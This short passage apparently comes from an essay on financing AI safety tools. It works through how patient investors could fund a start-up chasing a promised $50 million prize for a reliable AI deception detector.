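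Patient money could be useful for AI safety tools. Suppose donors promise $50 million for a reliable deception detector, and a start-up has a 20% chance of earning it. The expected payment is $10 million. An investor who wants 25% a year could put in about $5.1 million for a payment in year three, but only $1.1 million for one in year ten. An investor who accepts 7% could still put in about $5.1 million for a payment in year ten. So a patient fund could finance research that the promise alone would not get funded, provided the donors can write a good test and still have the $50 million ten years later. There is a real risk that they won't have it if they plan to pay with shares in AI companies.
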